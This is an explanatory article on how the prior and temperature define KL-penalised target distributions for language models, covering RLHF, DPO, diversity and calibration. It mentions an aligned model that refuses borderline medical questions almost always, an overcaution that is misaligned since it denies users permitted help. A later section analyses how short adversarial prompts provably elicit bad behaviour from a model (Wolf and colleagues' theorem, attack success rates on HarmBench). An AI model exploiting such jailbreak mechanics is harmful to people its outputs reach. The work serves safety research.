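# Choosing the prior and tilt temperature when defining target distributions for language models

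## What is a target distribution, and which choices define it?

A target distribution is the probability distribution over texts that a designer wants a language model to have. It is used in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The designer first writes a formula for how probable each text should be, then trains a model, or selects among its samples, until the output comes close to that formula. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued for keeping these two stages separate. They also showed that a very common recipe for training chat models implicitly defines a target distribution.

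The usual target starts from a model that already exists and makes its better texts more likely:

p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In this formula, y is a text and p*(y) is its probability under the target. The prior, p0, is the existing model's distribution; papers also call it the reference model, the reference policy or the anchor. The reward r(y) is the text's score, and the temperature β is a positive number that sets how strongly the score counts, with a smaller β giving it more weight. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying each prior probability by exp(r(y)/β) and renormalising is called tilting the prior towards high reward. The target is therefore defined by the choice of prior, reward and temperature.

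### Language models as distributions over texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities for the tokens it contains. In most applications the text is a reply to a prompt, so each prompt has its own p0, p* and Z. The formulas here omit the prompt for brevity.

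Whole texts have tiny probabilities. A reply of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Researchers therefore work with the natural logarithms of probabilities, which are measured in nats. If the log-probabilities of two texts differ by 1 nat, one text is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as the other. If they differ by 2.30 nats, it is ten times as likely.

The prior can be a base model, an instruction-tuned model or an aligned model. A base model has been trained only to predict its pretraining data, which is mostly text from the internet. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) points out that this objective rewards imitating whatever the data contain, including insults, private information and falsehoods. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on example replies. Papers call this step supervised fine-tuning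 (SFT) and the result the SFT model. An aligned model has also been trained on human preferences or some other reward.

The usual choice of prior differs between fields. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline for training on human preferences in which the prior is the SFT model. Researchers working on mathematical reasoning often tilt a pretrained model directly.

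### Where the reward comes from

Some tasks allow an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a formal proof through a proof checker. The reward is then 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and researchers call it a verifiable reward. Most writing has no such check, so developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts what people would prefer.

Human labellers see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. To turn these picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It takes each reply to have a hidden score and gives the probability that a labeller prefers y to y′ as

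P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite choice gives the odds of preferring y to y′, exp(r(y) − r(y′)). Equal rewards mean even odds. If the reward for y is higher by 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1, or a 73% chance that the labeller chooses y. If it is higher by 2, they are 7.4 to 1, or 88%. In the set-up Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reward network often starts as a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number. It is then trained to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible.

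The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to a given prompt does not change any predicted preference, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero. The scores are also estimates from noisy data. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known preference datasets in which labellers agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

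### The training objective and the distribution that maximises it

Few developers start by writing down p*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on a reward model, they let a model π generate texts, score them, and adjust π to increase

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π, p0)

Here E is an average over texts sampled from π. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far π has moved from the prior:

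KL(π, p0) = E[log π(y) − log p0(y)]

The KL divergence is the average log-probability ratio between π and the prior, in nats, over the texts that π produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It penalizes a model lightly for dropping texts the prior would write, and heavily for often writing texts that are very unlikely under the prior. If a model stops writing half of what the prior would write and keeps the proportions within the other half, the divergence is only log 2 = 0.69 nats. The divergence is much larger if the model often writes something the prior gives one chance in a billion, since each such text contributes up to 20.7 nats to the average. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat.

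A few lines of algebra connect this objective to the target. Put both terms under one average and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β E[log π(y) − log p0(y) − r(y)/β]

Taking the logarithm of the target formula gives log p*(y) = log p0(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. The last two terms in the bracket can therefore go, and −log p*(y) − log Z takes their place:

J(π) = −β E[log π(y) − log p*(y) − log Z]

What remains of the average, apart from log Z, is by definition the KL divergence between π and p*, so

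J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, p*)

Z depends only on the prior, the reward and β, which training does not change, so maximising the penalised reward J is equivalent to minimising the divergence of π from the target p*. J reaches its maximum, β log Z, exactly when π equals p*.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the proof in this form and adds the corollary that if π is limited to some family of models, the best π in the family is the one with the smallest KL(π, p*). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives p* with calculus instead, setting the derivative of J with respect to each π(y) to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. The result requires only that β is positive, that the reward has an upper bound so that Z stays finite, and that π assigns probability only to texts that have nonzero probability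 under p0.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces this result to control theory in the mid-2000s (Todorov, Kappen) and to Ziebart's 2010 work on reinforcement learning, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The same note proves that no other distribution with the same average reward as p* is closer to the prior. Varying β therefore traces the best available tradeoff between reward and KL, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also notes. Maximizing reward within a fixed KL budget gives the same set of solutions, as *SPOT* (2026) proves.

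All of this assumes that the objective includes the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert restricts the equivalence to runs that include this term and lists 2026 recipes that have dropped it, including those for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. When β = 0, the formula for p* is undefined, and the objective alone no longer selects a distribution close to the prior.

### The odds rule

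The constant Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute for a real model. It disappears when one compares two texts:

p*(y)/p*(y′) = [p0(y)/p0(y′)] × exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

The target odds between two replies are their prior odds times a factor that depends only on β and the gap between their rewards. For example, suppose a weak model, asked for 17 × 6, has only three possible replies. Reply A is "112", which is wrong and has prior probability 0.90. Reply B is "102", with probability 0.09. Reply C is "17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102", with probability 0.01. A checker gives A a reward of 0 and gives B and C a reward of 1.

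| Reply | Prior | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "112" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| B: "102" | 0.09 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| C: "17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102" | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At β = 1, the weight of each correct reply is multiplied by e ≈ 2.72. The three weights become 0.90, 0.245 and 0.027, which sum to Z = 1.17, and dividing by Z gives the probabilities in the table. The wrong answer is still the most likely, because a factor of 2.72 is too small to overcome prior odds of 9 to 1 against a correct reply. At β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148, and the target gives a correct reply 94% of the time. The KL divergence of the target from the prior is 0.07 nats at β = 1 and 1.96 nats at β = 0.2.

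The ratio between the two correct replies, B and C, is 9 to 1 in both columns and would be the same at any temperature, because their rewards are equal and the exponential factor between them is 1. In general, the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of replies with equal rewards. A designer who wants the model to show its working, as C does, can't achieve this by changing β. That requires a reward that scores C above B, or a prior that already favours C.

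Under this rule, the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward changes the target in the same way as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the target unchanged, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward does not affect it.

### Pass-or-fail rewards and the filtered prior

As β goes to 0 in the toy case, the factor on the correct replies grows without limit, so the probability of reply A goes to 0 and those of B and C go to 0.9 and 0.1. This limit is the filtered prior, which is the prior conditioned on passing a yes-or-no check. If a sample from p0 passes with probability A₁, the filtered prior gives each passing text y probability p0(y)/A₁ and each failing text probability zero. Korbak and colleagues, who take this way of defining a target from earlier work by Khalifa and others, give the example of a dialogue system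 that must never curse. The filter removes every text that contains a curse word and keeps the relative odds of the others unchanged.

Many distributions pass the check every time. In the toy case, "always B", "always C" and every mixture of the two earn the full reward of 1, so reward alone doesn't favour any of them over the others. Dymetman shows that the filtered prior has the smallest KL divergence from the prior among these distributions, equal to −log A₁, or 2.30 nats here. Adding a vanishingly small KL penalty to the objective is therefore enough to select the filtered prior.

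Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the filtered prior directly as the target for a model that writes formal proofs, without taking a limit. They then choose separately how to measure a trained model's distance from that target. This choice matters because a real model may not be able to match the target. Dymetman cites known cases where a simple check produces a filtered prior that no model generating one token at a time can represent exactly, and argues that training at very small β can then make the model concentrate on a handful of correct texts.

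### The same prior and temperature in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same p0 and β but no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its derivation solves the target formula for the reward. If a model π is the tilted target for some reward, then that reward must be r(y) = β log[π(y)/p0(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels Z, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The loss for each labelled pair is then −log σ(β log[π(y_w)/p0(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/p0(y_l)]), where y_w is the reply the labeller chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen reply compared with the rejected one, where each is measured relative to its probability under p0. The developer still has to choose p0. Rafailov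 and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the pairs when they have it, and otherwise fit a substitute by training on the preferred replies.

### A warning about symbols

Papers disagree about what β stands for. In RLHF and DPO it is normally the KL coefficient, which is the temperature. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, write the tilt as exp(βr) and set β to 15, so their β is the inverse temperature and the corresponding temperature is 1/15, or about 0.067. The mistake is a costly one to make. At a temperature of 15, one unit of reward multiplies the odds between two texts by 1.07; at an inverse temperature of 15, it multiplies them by 3.3 million. (Their training loss also divides log-probabilities by the length of the reply, so the tilt that it aims for depends on length as well.)

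The use of other letters also varies between papers. Dymetman writes λ for the inverse temperature, *GIFT* (2026) uses λ for the KL coefficient itself, and *SPOT* uses γ for the inverse temperature. Below, β is always the temperature, and λ = 1/β is the number of nats of log-probability that one unit of reward adds.

### Alignment as updating a prior

Korbak and colleagues first consider what happens without the prior. If the only objective is to maximise average reward and one text scores highest, the optimal model produces that text every time. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and flawed rewards. Better exploration would not help, because it does not change the optimum. A perfect reward would not help either, because nobody wants a model that can write only one text, even if that text really is the best. The researchers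 cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code.

There are two arguments for defining a full distribution even for tasks like translation and summarization, where users may want only the single best output. The distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty, and the most probable output is often a poor one.

The argument concerns the optimum of the objective, and a training run can stop well short of it. Lambert shows a run of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with β = 0 over about a million episodes. The verifiable reward climbs while the KL from the starting model rises and then fluctuates, and Lambert describes the curves as healthy. So reward maximisation does not ruin every model. Korbak and colleagues established that nothing in the bare objective prevents collapse, so if a run avoids it, something else prevented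 it, such as the starting point, the algorithm or an early stop.

With the KL term added, p* has the form of a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior multiplied by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalised. Here exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood. For example, if r(y) is the log probability that a text y is inoffensive and β = 1, then exp(r/β) is a true likelihood, and p* is the prior conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If one text is inoffensive with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, the update triples the odds of the first against the second. For an arbitrary reward, exp(r/β) is not the probability of anything in particular, so Fan calls this a generalised Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood.

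This reading separates choosing the target from finding a way to sample from something close to it. Korbak and colleagues call these modelling and inference, and the language of reinforcement learning does not distinguish them. The same target can be approximated in many ways. KL-penalised reinforcement learning is one. Another, which Fan analyses, is supervised training on samples from the prior, with each sample weighted by exp(r/β). For a yes-or-no check, sampling from the prior and discarding the failures is enough, with no training.

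If a deployed model curses, either the target gave cursing too much probability or the model never got close to the target. These problems need different fixes, because if the target is bad, a better optimiser only brings the model closer to it.

Korbak and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for training language models. Their evidence is that reward maximisation without a divergence term degenerates, while methods that minimise a different divergence, and so fall outside reinforcement learning, work about as well as RLHF. This is a fair reason to prefer the distributional view, but the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, p*) cannot settle the matter alone, because it shows only that maximising J and minimising the divergence from p* are equivalent. Whichever framework one prefers, the distributional view has the practical benefit that one can write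 down, inspect and criticise the target before training starts.

They concede in their paper that the Bayesian perspective offers "limited guidance" for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, which include β. The same problem applies to the prior. In textbook Bayesian statistics, a prior records what someone believed before seeing the evidence, and the likelihood comes with its own scale. Here, p0 is a network that somebody trained for another purpose, shaped by whatever its data contained, and β is a number that the developer sets. Bayes' rule specifies how to combine p0 and β with a reward, but not which network or value of β to use.

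## Should the prior be a base pretrained model, given the undesired text it contains?

The tilt multiplies the prior's probabilities, so a good reply that the prior almost never writes stays rare unless its reward is very large. Researchers call the probability that a prior gives to good replies its coverage. A base model has the widest coverage because it has learned to continue almost any online text, in many styles and from many points of view, and nobody has yet trained it towards one designer's idea of a good answer.

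The same breadth includes undesired text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, points out that base models reproduce such text indiscriminately. Base models also tend to continue a question as if it were part of a document instead of answering it, and moving them into a chat format uses some of the KL budget.

A base model also has biases, since its developers chose the data. But these biases come mostly from the text it learned from, whereas an aligned model's probabilities have already been reweighted by an earlier reward.

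### Variety

The prior alone fixes the relative probabilities of replies with equal rewards, so a narrow prior gives a narrow target at every temperature. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much narrower aligned models are, using Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. They compared 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, drew 16 outputs for each prompt, and scored variety as the average distance in meaning between those outputs, where 0 means that all the outputs have the same meaning. The base model averaged 0.32, the finished reasoning model 0.12 and the finished chat model 0.11. The wording of the outputs did not narrow in the same way, and on some tasks it became more varied, so the finished models were expressing much the same content in different words.

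Six other checkpoints came from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and they kept 93% of its variety on average. These runs are the experiment's closest match to using a base model as the prior, but they had no KL penalty and so, strictly speaking, no target p*.

The directly trained checkpoints also produced lower-quality answers and stories than the finished models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered between 50% and 61% correctly at the first attempt, while the base model scored 56% and the finished reasoning model 93%. A language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred the directly trained checkpoints' stories to the base model's only about half the time. None of the rewards used on these checkpoints concerned stories.

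Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those did no harm. To exclude them, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. Less than 10% of the narrowing remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. The narrowing is harder to defend on contested questions of value, where there is no error to remove and the reasoning model lost 78% of the base model's variety.

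Coverage on GSM8K was high for every checkpoint, including the base model, with at least one of 16 samples correct for 94–97% of the problems. The base model could already produce the right answers, but unreliably, and tilting with an automatic check can repair that kind of weakness.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the same narrowing token by token in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They used the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. Even a factor of 2 removes 0.69 nats of entropy per token, or 69 nats over a reply of 100 tokens.

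They also found that a base model's branching factor drops when its reply begins with a few words typical of an aligned model, such as "Sure". They suggest that alignment mostly steers a model toward predictable continuations that the base model can already produce. If so, a designer can still reach those continuations from a base model, but starting from an aligned model means losing much of the probability on the others.

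Some tasks need unpredictable outputs. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at two sizes, with four aligned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned versions strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base model's. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so alignment probably exaggerated a bias from pretraining.

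In rock-paper-scissors, the models played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read their move probabilities and counter the most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 percentage points more rounds than it won, and for Meta's own aligned version the gap was 50 points.

The poetry test was small, with five poems per model on each of four topics. Human judges ranked the base model first for originality on all four topics but never for pleasantness. Their overall preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training a model on such judgements builds that preference into the prior, and a designer who wants original poems then has to undo it.

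### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Calibration matters for a prior because the reward adjusts the prior odds. Suppose the evidence supports odds of 60 to 40 for one answer over another, but an overconfident prior gives 95 to 5. To make the second answer more likely, its reward advantage divided by β must then exceed 2.94 nats, instead of the 0.41 needed with calibrated odds.

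Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They measured expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To compute it, they took the probability each model gave to each answer letter, sorted these probabilities into ten bands, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

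| Model and prompt format | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned model, plain prompt | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned model, chat format | 0.22 |

Calibration error rose in all six pairs, from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. The tuned models' confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were correct, even though accuracy improved in every pair, by 4.8 percentage points on average. One likely cause, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

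*Mapping from Meaning* (2025), an older comparison, supports the same conclusion. It tested Llama 2 with reworded versions of the same questions and found that the base model was well calibrated on individual wordings, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

However, the base models' calibration advantage concerns the probabilities they assign to answer tokens. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the base models' error was between 0.17 and 0.52, which was poor, though still better than the tuned models' error. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about real-world statistical distributions, found that instruction-tuned models did at least as well as their base versions, though both scored poorly. So good calibration on exam questions does not make a base model a reliable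 source of population statistics.

### How much undesired text survives the tilt

Let B be a set of bad texts with total prior probability b, and suppose that every text in B scores g lower than every text outside it. The odds rule then gives

p*(B) / [1 − p*(B)] = b / (1 − b) × exp(−g/β)

If a prior writes something bad 2% of the time, the odds are 0.0204. With a gap of 2 and β = 1, the exponential factor is e⁻² = 0.135, so 0.28% of the target's texts are bad. At β = 0.1, the factor is e⁻²⁰, and about four texts in 100 billion are bad.

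This calculation assumes that the reward detects the fault every time. The table gives three other cases with the same 2% prior.

| How the reward scores bad texts | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lower, always | 0.28% | 0.000000004% |
| 2 lower for 95% of them, no difference for the rest | 0.36% | 0.10% |
| No difference | 2% | 2% |
| 0.3 higher | 2.7% | 29% |

If the reward doesn't distinguish bad texts from good ones, the factor is 1 at every temperature and the full 2% survives. If it misses one bad text in twenty, lowering β can't reduce the share of bad texts below about 0.1%. When rewards vary within each group, the odds of a bad text are multiplied by the ratio of the average of exp(r/β) over the bad texts to its average over the others, both taken under the prior. At small β the highest-scoring texts dominate both averages, so the bad texts that survive are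 the ones the reward model rates highest.

The last row is the most worrying. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.3 means that labellers choose the faulty reply 57% of the time, a mild preference that is easy to overlook. This difference multiplies the odds of the fault by e³ ≈ 20 at β = 0.1 and by 403 at β = 0.05, where 89% of the target's texts have the fault.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others showing that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Under such a reward, a smaller β makes overconfidence more common.

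Lowering β therefore removes only the faults that the reward detects, and it amplifies any that the reward favours. A better prior helps in every case. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log target odds = log prior odds − g/β

so the two contributions simply add. Cutting the prior's bad texts from 2% to 0.02% is worth 4.6 nats whatever the reward does. A fault that the reward misses stays at 0.02%, and one that it favours by 0.3 reaches 0.4% at β = 0.1 instead of 29%.

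### Can a prompt bring the undesired text back?

These percentages describe ordinary prompts, but an attacker can choose prompts that make a bad reply from the prior more likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will always elicit the bad behaviour, however rare it is to begin with.

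They write the model's distribution over texts, before any prompt, as a mixture:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component with weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. They might correspond to different sources of training data, such as an abusive forum and an encyclopaedia. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The theorem needs two assumptions about the bad component. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from P₊: as one samples sentence after sentence from P₋, each new sentence must be more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by at least d nats on average. (The paper writes β for this quantity, which has nothing to do with the temperature.)

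The proof builds the attack by sampling the prompt from P₋ itself. Each sentence of such a prompt is evidence that the text comes from the bad component, and the model's next-token probabilities take that evidence into account just as Bayes' rule would. The odds of the bad component start at α/(1 − α) and grow by a factor of roughly e^d with each sentence. For any small ε, there is a prompt of

(1/d) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

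sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. The length depends only on the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour a million times rarer adds 13.8/d sentences.

For Llama models and behaviours such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences. They also tried the attack on Llama 2 13B Chat. The true bad component of a real model is not accessible, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and sampled prompts from it. About three sentences were enough to make the chat model behave badly. A standard system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

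Together, the theorem and the survival formula show how much longer the tilt makes the attacker's prompt. A tilt with gap g subtracts g/β from the log-odds of a bad reply, and each sentence of the prompt adds about d, so the attacker needs roughly g/(βd) extra sentences to offset the tilt. With a gap of 2 and β = 0.1, which made bad replies almost vanish on ordinary prompts, that is between one and four sentences. Even this much protection requires that the reward still detects the fault under the attacker's prompt and that training has reached the target there.

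Other defences have a similar effect in this framework. Sampling 1,000 replies and keeping the best-scoring one adds log 1000 = 6.9 nats, which is less than one and a half sentences at d = 5. A fixed system prompt forces the attacker to write extra text in proportion to the system prompt's length.

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem also requires a coherent bad component that keeps its behaviour under any prompt and stays distinct from the good component however long the text grows. A nonzero probability is not enough, because standard language models give every text some probability above zero, including correct instructions for things they know nothing about, and no short prompt will reliably extract those. If the difference between the components fades with length, the simple logarithmic formula no longer holds, as the paper's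 appendix states.

The theorem also does not guarantee a long harmful document, because the score covers only the next sentence. A cap on prompt length can block the attack if the model is well enough aligned. The theorem applies only to a model with frozen weights and no external safeguards, such as a separate check on prompts or outputs. Wolf and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that intervening while the model runs, for example by steering its internal activations, might repair the weakness.

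Even so, the experiment suggests that the mechanism is real and that the prompts can be short. The estimated d was about five times larger in the aligned Llama 2 model than in its base version. The paper conjectures that alignment makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, which would be a drawback of aligned priors.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They split a prompt into a topic and an instruction, and let the attacker reword only the instruction. If the attacker can shift the model's distribution over replies by a limited amount, the probability of a successful attack has a lower bound that rises with the size of that shift and with the ratio of harmful to safe replies available on the topic. They assume that alignment does not eliminate the harmful replies learned in pretraining,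 so the argument assumes much of its conclusion.

Their more useful point is that the KL penalty keeps harmful replies possible, since any reply with non-zero probability under the prior also has non-zero probability under p*. This is correct, but a non-zero probability can be four in 100 billion. On ordinary prompts, how likely harmful replies are matters more than whether they are possible at all. On hostile prompts, the prior's behaviour given that prompt matters most.

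### Ways to improve the prior

The most direct remedy is to remove bad text before pretraining. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture, this lowers α because the component weights reflect the sources in the training data. Su and colleagues prove a bound implying that a model that fits its pretraining data well will also imitate any harmful text in that data, which gives a formal reason to expect removing such text to have an effect.

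By the survival formula, filtering that makes bad text 100 times rarer lowers the target's odds of bad text by the same factor at every β, including for faults that the later reward misses. But this reduction is 4.6 nats, so when d is 5 or more, an attacker can offset it by adding less than one sentence to the prompt. Partial filtering therefore reduces accidental harm well but defends only weakly against deliberate misuse. Filtering would defend better against misuse if it removed the bad component almost completely, leaving no coherent P₋ for a prompt to elicit.

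Filtering also has drawbacks. A data filter misses some undesired text, and if the reward fails to penalise the same kind of text, nothing removes the fault. Su and colleagues note that people disagree about what is harmful and that a varied corpus helps a model represent different cultural preferences. Another argument for keeping some toxic text is that a model may need examples of abuse to recognise it, and later correction relies on that recognition.

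Training on labelled text avoids this last problem, because the model is still trained on the bad text but learns to distinguish it from the rest. Korbak and co-authors compared ways of using human preferences during pretraining, in work published in 2023 and included in his thesis. The most successful method was also one of the simplest: they scored the training text, trained the model to predict text given its score, and then asked for text with a good score. This gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other pretraining methods they tried. Using feedback from the start also tended to work better than adding it only in fine-tuning.

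Conditioning the prior on a good label is the Bayesian update described earlier, a tilt by log P(good | y) at β = 1. The designer can then use the resulting distribution as a new prior and tilt it with another reward.

The share of bad text that remains after conditioning on a "good" label depends on how accurate the labels are. If the labeller marks 5% of bad texts and 95% of good ones as good, a 2% share of bad text falls to about 0.1%. The model can still produce bad text, though, and anyone who can change the label can ask for it.

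An option that takes less compute is to keep the base model's weights unchanged and prepend a prompt, such as the opening of a conversation with a careful and honest expert. The prior is then p0(y | role prompt). This uses the mechanism of Wolf and colleagues' attack in reverse, since each well-behaved sentence in the prompt is evidence for the good component. The prior is still vulnerable to that attack, because an attacker who can add text can supply evidence for the bad component. The prompt also reduces the variety that made the base model attractive, if Yang and colleagues are right that a few aligned-sounding words are enough to narrow its output.

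The best measurement of a prompted prior here comes from an instruction-tuned model. In DPO training, Su and colleagues put a sentence before each harmful prompt in the reference model's input, asking for a response that followed community guidelines and ethical standards. The model being trained received the original prompt. In the target formula, this replaces the prior p0(y | x) with p0(y | safety sentence, x) for harmful prompts and leaves the reward and β unchanged.

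They then ran 11 kinds of attack from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The average success rate was 42.0% after ordinary DPO and 37.0% with the prompted prior. On 100 requests from AdvBench, a second collection, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. On a general test of helpfulness, ordinary DPO scored 6.8 and the version with the prompted prior scored 6.6, both above the starting model's 6.3.

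Changing only the prior made the model measurably safer without requiring more training, but more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still worked. Adding the safety sentence to harmless prompts as well made safety worse. It is unclear whether a base model would respond the same way, since it has had less training in following such requests.

The last option is a hard filter, which removes bad texts from the prior and renormalizes it. If those texts make up 2% of the prior, the filtered prior has a KL divergence of only −log 0.98 ≈ 0.02 nats from the original. The filter also gives the texts it catches zero probability, which no finite reward can do at a positive temperature.

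Even after filtering, the share of bad texts depends on the prior. Suppose the filter catches 95% of bad texts and passes every good one. On ordinary prompts, where 2% of the prior's texts are bad, about 0.1% of the texts that pass are bad. If an attacker's prompt raises the prior's share of bad texts to 99%, the same filter passes 5% of those and all of the remaining 1%, so 83% of the texts that pass are bad.

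## What changes when the prior is an instruction-tuned or aligned model?

Developers who train a chat model on human preferences usually take an instruction-tuned model as the prior, most often the one training starts from. Cha and Cho (2025) observe in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that researchers have studied in detail how to penalise distance from the prior but mostly taken the choice of prior for granted. That choice matters because an instruction-tuned model's probabilities reflect earlier decisions about what a good reply looks like, and the tilt carries those decisions into the target.

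### Why the instruction-tuned model became the default

Using the SFT model as the prior is partly a matter of convenience. A developer who wants a chat model starts from one that can already chat, and if that model is also the prior, training begins with no KL penalty. A better reason is that the KL penalty then discourages text that the SFT model would hardly ever write, where the reward model's scores are less trustworthy. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, labellers compare replies from the SFT model, so the reward model learns to score text of that kind.

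An instruction-tuned model also follows the chat format already, which saves KL. Suppose a base model answers a question in the style of a chat assistant 1% of the time, and otherwise continues it as a forum thread or an exam paper. For any model π that always answers in chat style,

KL(π, p0) = log(1/0.01) + KL(π, p0 given chat style)

The first term is 4.6 nats. This penalty applies even to a model whose replies are no better than the base model's own chat-style replies. At β = 0.1, it subtracts 0.46 units of reward from every reply.

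The tilted target may also keep some replies in the wrong format. By the odds rule, chat-style replies need a reward advantage of 4.6β to reach even odds and 9.2β to make up 99% of replies. At β = 1, an advantage of 9.2 would mean that labellers choose the chat-style reply about 9,999 times in 10,000. At β = 0.1, the advantage is 0.92, which corresponds to a 72% preference. The format is therefore a serious obstacle at high temperatures but a small one at low temperatures, provided the reward model can distinguish chat style from other formats.

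This penalty is the same for every chat-style reply, so it doesn't affect their relative odds. A designer can avoid most of it without instruction tuning by using a prompt that makes the base model write in chat style half the time, which reduces the penalty to 0.7 nats. Instruction tuning also removes the penalty, but it changes the relative odds among chat-style replies.

### What the target inherits

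The target distribution inherits the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3, along with earlier annotators' preferences. Suppose those annotators liked caution, and the aligned model refuses a borderline medical question 99% of the time. A new reward must then favour answering by more than 4.6β before an answer becomes more likely than a refusal.

An organisation that buys access to an aligned model can't apply a new tilt to its weights, and has to rely on prompts. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, models this position. The feasible set contains every distribution over recommended actions whose KL divergence from the model's default recommendations is at most κ, where κ stands for how far prompts and context can move the model. If the model recommends an option with probability p by default, bringing it to an even split requires

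κ ≥ ½ log[1 / (4p(1 − p))]

This is 0.51 nats for a default of 90%, 1.61 nats for 99% and 2.76 nats for 99.9%.

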